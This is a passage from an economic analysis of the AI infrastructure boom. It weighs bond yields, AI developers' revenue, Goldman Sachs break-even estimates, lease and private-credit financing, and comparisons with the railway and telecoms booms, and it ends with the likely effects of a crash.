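| Singularity scenario | 4.18% | 1.00% |
| AI is the whole economy | 4.16% | 3.53% |

In the table, the safe rate rises by at most about half a percentage point, even when AI is the whole economy, because people keep saving when they are unsure whether the jumps will come. Investors instead demand a higher return on risky assets, which do well only if the jumps arrive. Real yields actually rose by 0.9 points over the past year, more than any rise in the table, although the model gives rises of up to about two points if people dislike risk less and AI is the whole economy. Bond yields are therefore compatible with the optimism in companies' budgets, whether or not AI caused the rise.

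The two groups are also betting on different periods. A company that buys servers needs to earn back their cost in about four years, and it can profit from a boom like that of the late 1990s, which Halperin considers entirely plausible, without explosive growth. Someone who buys a 30-year bond also has to think about the 2040s and 2050s. They may think explosive growth is unlikely in that time, or may expect it but doubt that ordinary savers will share in the gains. Some buyers, such as pension funds that need a guaranteed income, may hold the bond without any strong view about AI.

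Bond yields are hard to reconcile with confident forecasts of explosive growth within a few decades. Davidson's median date for full automation was 2043. If investors saw a 50% chance of 30% growth from that year, the formula behind the earlier bond table would put the 30-year real yield at about 4.2%, compared with 2.75% when Halperin checked it in March. Anyone who shares Davidson's forecast and expects automation to raise growth that much must believe either that bond investors are wrong or that they have a reason to keep saving despite expecting such growth.

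## Can AI revenue and borrowing support the spending?

Data centres built in 2026 have to earn back most of their cost within about five years, because the chips inside them lose value quickly. AI revenue is growing fast, but it is still small compared with what companies are spending.

OpenAI's annualised revenue (recent sales scaled up to a full year) was about $50 billion at the end of November, roughly the same as two months earlier, The Wall Street Journal reported. OpenAI says it is growing rapidly. Its third-quarter revenue was $10 billion, almost three times as much as a year earlier, and its adjusted operating loss was $10.9 billion, according to The Next Web. It spent about $2.10 for every dollar of revenue.

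Anthropic's annualised revenue was $81 billion at the end of October, up from $47 billion in May. Part of its lead over OpenAI comes from counting sales through its partners in full. Counted that way, OpenAI's annualised revenue in September was about $70 billion, according to Axios.

The two developers bring in $131 billion a year on their usual figures, about a sixth of the $795 billion the five largest US spenders will probably invest in 2026. This comparison understates what the spending will earn, since a server bought in 2026 will bring in money for several years. It also leaves out other AI income, such as the extra advertising Meta sells because AI has improved its choice of what people see. Nobody outside these companies can separate that income from the rest of their sales.

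By the middle of 2026, public cloud revenue at Amazon, Microsoft and Alphabet was growing quickly too, at more than 45% a year, and their combined order backlog had risen 152% in a year to about $1.69 trillion, according to 赵, in *高盛测算：“AI第二阶段”的“资本缺口”要怎么补？*. Investors now broadly agree that the money spent between 2023 and 2025 is earning good returns but have doubts about the much larger sums that followed, according to 金融界's *高盛测算AI算力豪赌* (2026).

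### Counting the same dollar twice

Adding the developers' revenue to the cloud companies' revenue would overstate what users pay for AI. If users pay a developer $100 and the developer pays $70 of that to a cloud company for computing, the two firms report a total of $170 in revenue, but only $100 came from users.

Cloud companies can also earn more from an AI company than its users pay it. OpenAI planned to spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, or an average of $12.5 billion a quarter, and its customers paid it $10 billion in the third quarter. Investors covered the rest, so some of the cloud companies' sales to OpenAI will last only as long as investors keep funding it.

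### How much revenue would be enough

In September a Goldman Sachs team led by Ryan Hammond estimated that the five companies would need about $300 billion of AI revenue a year to break even on their spending, according to البيان's *1.2 تريليون دولار إنفاق عمالقة الذكاء الاصطناعي في 2027* (2026). For the companies to earn strong returns, users would have to spend about $1 trillion a year on AI applications. Application makers and model developers would probably keep much of the difference.

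Another Goldman team, led by Eric Sheridan, published a more detailed calculation the same month. It covers the $1.73 trillion that six companies (the same five and SpaceX) will spend in 2026 and 2027. 赵 gives the assumptions:

- $1.21 trillion goes on chips, servers and networks that last five years, and $518 billion on land and buildings that last fifteen.
- A gigawatt of capacity costs about $42 billion to build and $836 million a year to run, so the whole investment costs about $34 billion a year to run.
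- The companies want a 15% return after tax. Sheridan's team seems to apply this to half the outlay, roughly the average value of the equipment as it wears out. That comes to $130 billion a year, or $164 billion before tax.

The revenue needed each year is then

$1,210 billion ÷ 5 + $518 billion ÷ 15 + $34 billion + $164 billion ≈ $475 billion.

Sheridan's team puts the total for 2028 to 2030 at $1.42 trillion. Without any return, it is $920 billion, or $307 billion a year. Hammond's $300 billion is so close to that annual figure that "break even" there probably means recovering the costs without earning a return.

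The table repeats the calculation for other chip lifetimes.

| Chips last | Yearly revenue to recover costs | Yearly revenue for a 15% return |
|---|---|---|
| 6 years | $271 billion | $435 billion |
| 5 years | $311 billion | $475 billion |
| 4 years | $371 billion | $535 billion |
| 3 years | $472 billion | $636 billion |

If chips last three years instead of six, the companies need another $202 billion a year, which raises the break-even figure by 74%.

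A three-year life for AI chips looks too short so far, since H100s date from 2022 and their rents were still high in spring 2026. But chips are scarce, and rents will probably fall once supply catches up. New chips offer 30% more computing power per dollar each year. If rents fell to match, an old chip would earn 23% less each year and bring in only 3.4 times its first-year revenue over six years. That is slightly less than it would earn if its rent stayed the same and it failed after three and a half years. The rent a chip can earn therefore matters more than whether it still works after six years.

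Rental prices have some room to fall from current levels. Morgan Stanley assumes that a gigawatt of rented chips brings in $22.9 billion a year, about twice the $11.6 billion needed for Sheridan's 15% return. If rents fell 23% a year, they would halve in a little over two and a half years.

Other estimates of what companies need to earn are much higher. *$6T in annual AI revenue needed to pay off data center investments* (Cooter, 2026) reports a figure 20 times Hammond's. On Sheridan's assumptions, $6 trillion a year would pay a 15% return on about $22 trillion of data centres, so it can't be the revenue needed for what companies have bought so far. In January, Goldman's Ben Snider estimated that with capex averaging $500 billion a year from 2025 to 2027, the companies would need total annual profits of more than $1 trillion to keep the returns their investors were used to (Fortune, 2026).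 At the time, analysts expected profits of $450 billion for 2026. Capex is now heading for an average of about $755 billion over those three years, which would raise the required profit to roughly $1.5 trillion.

Sheridan's test is easier to pass because it leaves out spending after 2027. Goldman expects the six companies to spend another $4.14 trillion between 2028 and 2030, an average of $1.38 trillion a year. If the 2026–27 investment earned its full 15%, it would provide about $400 billion a year in cash after running costs and tax, less than a third of the average annual spending. The companies would have to fund the rest from their other businesses or by borrowing.

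### From cash flow to debt

The big technology companies paid for their early AI investment out of profits. In 2026 their combined capex will exceed their combined operating cash flow for the first time, according to *Financing the AI Buildout* (Van Nieuwerburgh, 2026). They have plenty of room to borrow. At the end of 2025, for example, Meta's debt was only 4% of its total value with its shares counted at their market price, or 25% using the value in its accounts.

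Bonds are the simplest way to borrow, but they add visibly to a company's debt, while leases often don't. Van Nieuwerburgh cites an estimate by the credit-rating firm Moody's that the hyperscalers have promised about $970 billion in future lease payments, of which $660 billion does not yet appear on their balance sheets. A lender who looked only at reported debt would think these companies safer than they are.

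Meta financed its Hyperion data centre this way. It sold 80% of the $30 billion project to the investment firm Blue Owl for about $2.5 billion, and the joint venture borrowed $27 billion. Meta will rent the site from 2029 under five four-year leases. It can leave at the end of any of them, but if the site then sells for less than a guaranteed minimum, Meta must pay the difference. Meta must either keep renting or leave and guarantee the sale price, yet under current accounting rules neither obligation counts as a debt until it chooses.

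The joint venture pays 6.58% interest, at least a percentage point more than Meta would probably have paid on its own bonds. The extra interest comes to more than $5 billion over the life of the debt. Van Nieuwerburgh thinks this cost is worth it for Meta, because investors value it as a software company and might value it less if it owned a lot of infrastructure.

Debt covers 90% of the project's cost, so a 10% fall in the value of the site would wipe out its owners' stake. Meta's guarantee protects the lenders, but lenders to a project with a weaker tenant would not have that protection. OpenAI and Anthropic have no public credit rating, so a hyperscaler often leases the building and rents the computing power to them.

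Much of the lending comes from private credit, meaning loans from investment funds instead of banks. *Financing the AI boom* (Aldasoro, Doerr and Rees, 2026), a bulletin from the Bank for International Settlements, found that these funds had lent more than $200 billion to AI-related companies, up from almost nothing ten years earlier, and estimated that the total could reach $300–600 billion by 2030. The average fund had only about 5% of its loans in AI, so widespread defaults by AI companies would hurt most funds without ruining them.

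The funds charged AI companies 6.2 percentage points above the benchmark interest rate, and other borrowers 6.1. Aldasoro and colleagues think these ordinary loan terms contradict AI companies' very high share prices, and that either lenders are underestimating the risk or shareholders are overestimating future profits. But the loan terms and share prices can be consistent, because a lender gets the same interest whether a company's profits double or increase tenfold. A company with a small chance of enormous success can therefore have expensive shares and still be an average credit risk.

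Banks are more exposed than the term "private credit" suggests. In an interview about the paper, Van Nieuwerburgh said that data-centre deals of this kind had produced about $1.4 trillion of debt and that banks held roughly half of it (reported by 许 in *史上最大投资潮！AI基建年均达美国GDP的3.6%，是铁路时代1.6倍、互联网时代的3倍*). Van Nieuwerburgh thinks it is too early to call this a danger to the financial system, and is more worried that nobody can trace who would bear the losses.

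### When suppliers fund their customers

Some of the money that AI developers spend comes from their own suppliers. Suppose a chipmaker invests $10 billion in an AI developer, which spends it all on the chipmaker's products. If these cost $3 billion to make, the chipmaker reports $7 billion of gross profit. In effect, it has swapped the products for shares that it values at $10 billion.

This can be a sensible trade. If the developer succeeds, the chipmaker gets a valuable stake for much less than an outside investor would pay. But the $10 billion of sales doesn't show that anyone else wants the chips. The chipmaker is also more exposed to a fall in demand for AI, which would reduce both its future sales and the value of its stake.

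Circular deals do the most harm when investors treat the resulting sales as independent evidence of demand and lend more because of them. In the late 1990s, equipment makers lent telecoms companies money to buy their equipment, and lost both the loans and the customers when the boom ended.

### How the boom compares with railways and telecoms

Van Nieuwerburgh projects that the United States will invest $10.3 trillion in AI infrastructure between 2025 and 2032. Relative to the size of the economy, this would exceed every earlier American boom in the table. The figures for railways and telecoms come from EconoTimes' *AI Infrastructure Scenario Would Top Past U.S. Investment Booms by GDP Share* (2026), and those for canals, electrification and highways come from 许.

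| American investment boom | Average yearly investment, as a share of GDP |
|---|---|
| Electrification | about 0.5% |
| Canals | about 0.66% |
| Interstate highways | about 1.1% |
| Telecoms and fibre, 1996–2003 | 1.10% |
| Railways, 1870–90 | 2.24% |
| AI, 2025–32 (projected) | 3.63% |

The projection assumes that developers finish 183 gigawatts of new capacity by 2032. The railway figure is also too low, because it leaves out locomotives and rolling stock.

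Goldman Sachs's estimates make the boom look more ordinary. They put AI investment inside the United States alone at 1.8% of GDP in 2026 and 2.8% in 2028, while earlier build-outs of comparable technologies peaked at 2–5%. Aldasoro and colleagues used data up to the middle of 2025, when spending on data centres and chip factories was about 1% of GDP. They found the boom smaller than several others, including Japan's commercial property boom in the 1980s, which was more than five times as large. AI investment will be exceptional only if the forecasts for the next few years come true.

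The clearest difference from telecoms is that AI chips are sold out and even old ones are in use. After the telecoms crash, companies were using only about 3% of the fibre they had laid, according to vedanjanam's *Financed Like Utilities*. Telecoms companies could also lay far more fibre than they needed at little extra cost, because digging the trench was the expensive part. A surplus AI chip costs as much as a useful one, so companies have a stronger reason to stop buying when demand weakens.

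Investors in the earlier booms lost heavily. The panics of 1873 and 1893 bankrupted hundreds of railways, and the telecoms crash destroyed about $2 trillion, vedanjanam writes. Unlike many of those companies, the hyperscalers have other businesses to fall back on, so their shareholders could absorb large losses without the companies going bankrupt. Landlords and lenders are in a weaker position. Van Nieuwerburgh points out that if demand for computing fell, a hyperscaler would probably move its work from rented buildings into its own.

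An AI crash would also leave less behind than the railway and fibre-optic crashes did. Railway lines and fibre-optic cables stayed useful for decades, and their new owners bought them cheaply. About two-thirds of the cost of an AI data centre is computing equipment. In Van Nieuwerburgh's example, a 200-megawatt site costs $8.2 billion, with $5.6 billion for equipment, $2.2 billion for the building and $0.4 billion for power connections. Five years after a crash, most of the remaining value would be in the building and power connections, which were worth $2.6 billion when new. The power connections might be the most useful part, because new ones take a long time to get.

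### Will demand keep up?

The optimists' best evidence is that customers want more than the companies can supply. S&P Global found in March that demand exceeded supply at Alphabet, Amazon and Microsoft, and Microsoft said in October that this was still true of its own business. AI models are also improving quickly, which gives customers new reasons to pay. Sheridan's team calculated that the three companies would need about $1 trillion of revenue between 2028 and 2030 to earn 15% on their 2026–27 investment. That is 59% of the orders they already had in June.

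| Company | Revenue needed in 2028–30, as a share of its order backlog |
|---|---|
| Microsoft | 40% |
| Amazon | 68% |
| Alphabet | 78% |

However, a few AI developers placed a large part of those orders, and they depend on investors for the money to pay for them. Anthropic alone has $900.9 billion of purchase and lease commitments, more than eleven times its annualised revenue. Not all of that is included in the $1.69 trillion, because some of the commitments are to other suppliers and Anthropic signed some after June. But if Anthropic or OpenAI could no longer raise money, much of the backlog would disappear. The backlog also includes some orders for things other than cloud services.

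Forecasts of higher capex are not evidence that customers will pay for it. A widely used Goldman Sachs baseline projects that AI capex will grow from $765 billion in 2026 to $1.6 trillion a year. The projection starts from analysts' estimates of Nvidia's sales and does not forecast how many people will use AI.

Usage forecasts are a better guide. Goldman Sachs expects AI models to process 24 times as many tokens (the small units of text they read and write) in 2030 as in 2026, which is growth of about 2.2 times a year. The world's AI computing power has been growing about 2.6 times a year. If each token needed as much computing as it does now, supply would outgrow demand even on this optimistic forecast. Better algorithms would widen the gap by reducing the computing each token needs, while larger models and research experiments would use some of the surplus.

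AI revenue depends as much on prices as on usage. If token usage rises 24-fold and the price per token falls by 87%, revenue roughly triples. If the price falls by 96%, revenue doesn't grow. Goldman Sachs expects falling costs to improve AI companies' profit margins, but competition could force the companies to pass the savings on to customers instead.

Ordinary chatbots are unlikely to fill the new data centres. Goldman Sachs' *A generational infrastructure buildout might hinge on AI agents* estimates that 5 trillion queries a year would bring model developers about $27 billion. If the cost of computing fell another thousandfold over ten years, answering those queries would cost less than $1 billion a year. The investment therefore depends on agents and other uses that need far more computing than a conversation. OpenAI's researchers already use agents worth $2,400 a day per person at list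 prices, so such demand exists, but few other employers have shown that they would pay nearly that much per worker.

Slow gains in measured productivity are another reason for caution. Liberty Street Economics (2026), the New York Fed's blog, describes a "productivity J-curve", in which companies adopting a new technology first spend money on reorganising work and preparing data, so their measured productivity can fall before it rises. Weak productivity figures therefore don't show that AI has failed. But customers who haven't yet gained much may be slow to spend more, and interest on data-centre debt is due in the meantime.

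The spending up to 2026 will probably pay for itself if rents stay anywhere near their present level. The case for the $4.14 trillion planned for 2028–30 is much weaker, because existing orders won't cover it and by then several years' worth of new chips will be competing for the same customers.

### What a crash would mean

A crash would noticeably damage the wider economy, though probably less than in 2008. Josh Bivens of the Economic Policy Institute, a Washington think tank, estimates that people cut spending by about two cents for each dollar they lose on shares. A $10 trillion fall in share prices would therefore reduce consumption by $200 billion, or 0.65% of US GDP. Falling house prices, which accounted for half of the lost wealth in 2008, reduce spending at least twice as much per dollar lost.

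If AI investment in the United States also fell by half from its 2026 level, total spending would drop by another 0.9% of GDP. Foreign factories would bear part of that loss, because the United States imports much of the hardware. Aldasoro and colleagues found that GDP growth slowed by more than a percentage point on average when earlier investment booms ended.

Such a crash would be weak evidence about AI's long-run value. Investors can be right about a technology and still lose everything because revenue arrives late. A data centre financed like Hyperion, with $27 billion of debt and $3 billion from its owners, but without Meta's guarantee, would owe about $1.8 billion a year in interest. If paying customers came two years late, the unpaid interest would exceed the owners' entire stake, and they could lose it even if the site then stayed full for twenty years.

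Competition can also pass most of the value to users, as it did with the railways. People kept travelling and sending goods by rail after the companies that built the lines had gone bankrupt. So share prices can collapse while the benefit to everyone else keeps growing.

A crash would still be evidence against some forecasts. Anyone who expected AI to earn trillions of dollars by 2030 would have to explain why its customers were not paying. The cause would matter too. If chip rents fell because too many chips arrived at once, while people used AI more than ever, companies would have built too much. If use and prices fell together, that would be a much worse sign for AI itself.

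In a glut, computing power would become cheap. A buyer who paid $10 billion for a data centre that cost $30 billion to build could make a profit at rents that had bankrupted its first owner, and researchers could afford many more experiments. But the chips would keep losing value during the bankruptcy proceedings, so the new owner would have much less time to profit from them than the buyers of bankrupt railways had with theirs.
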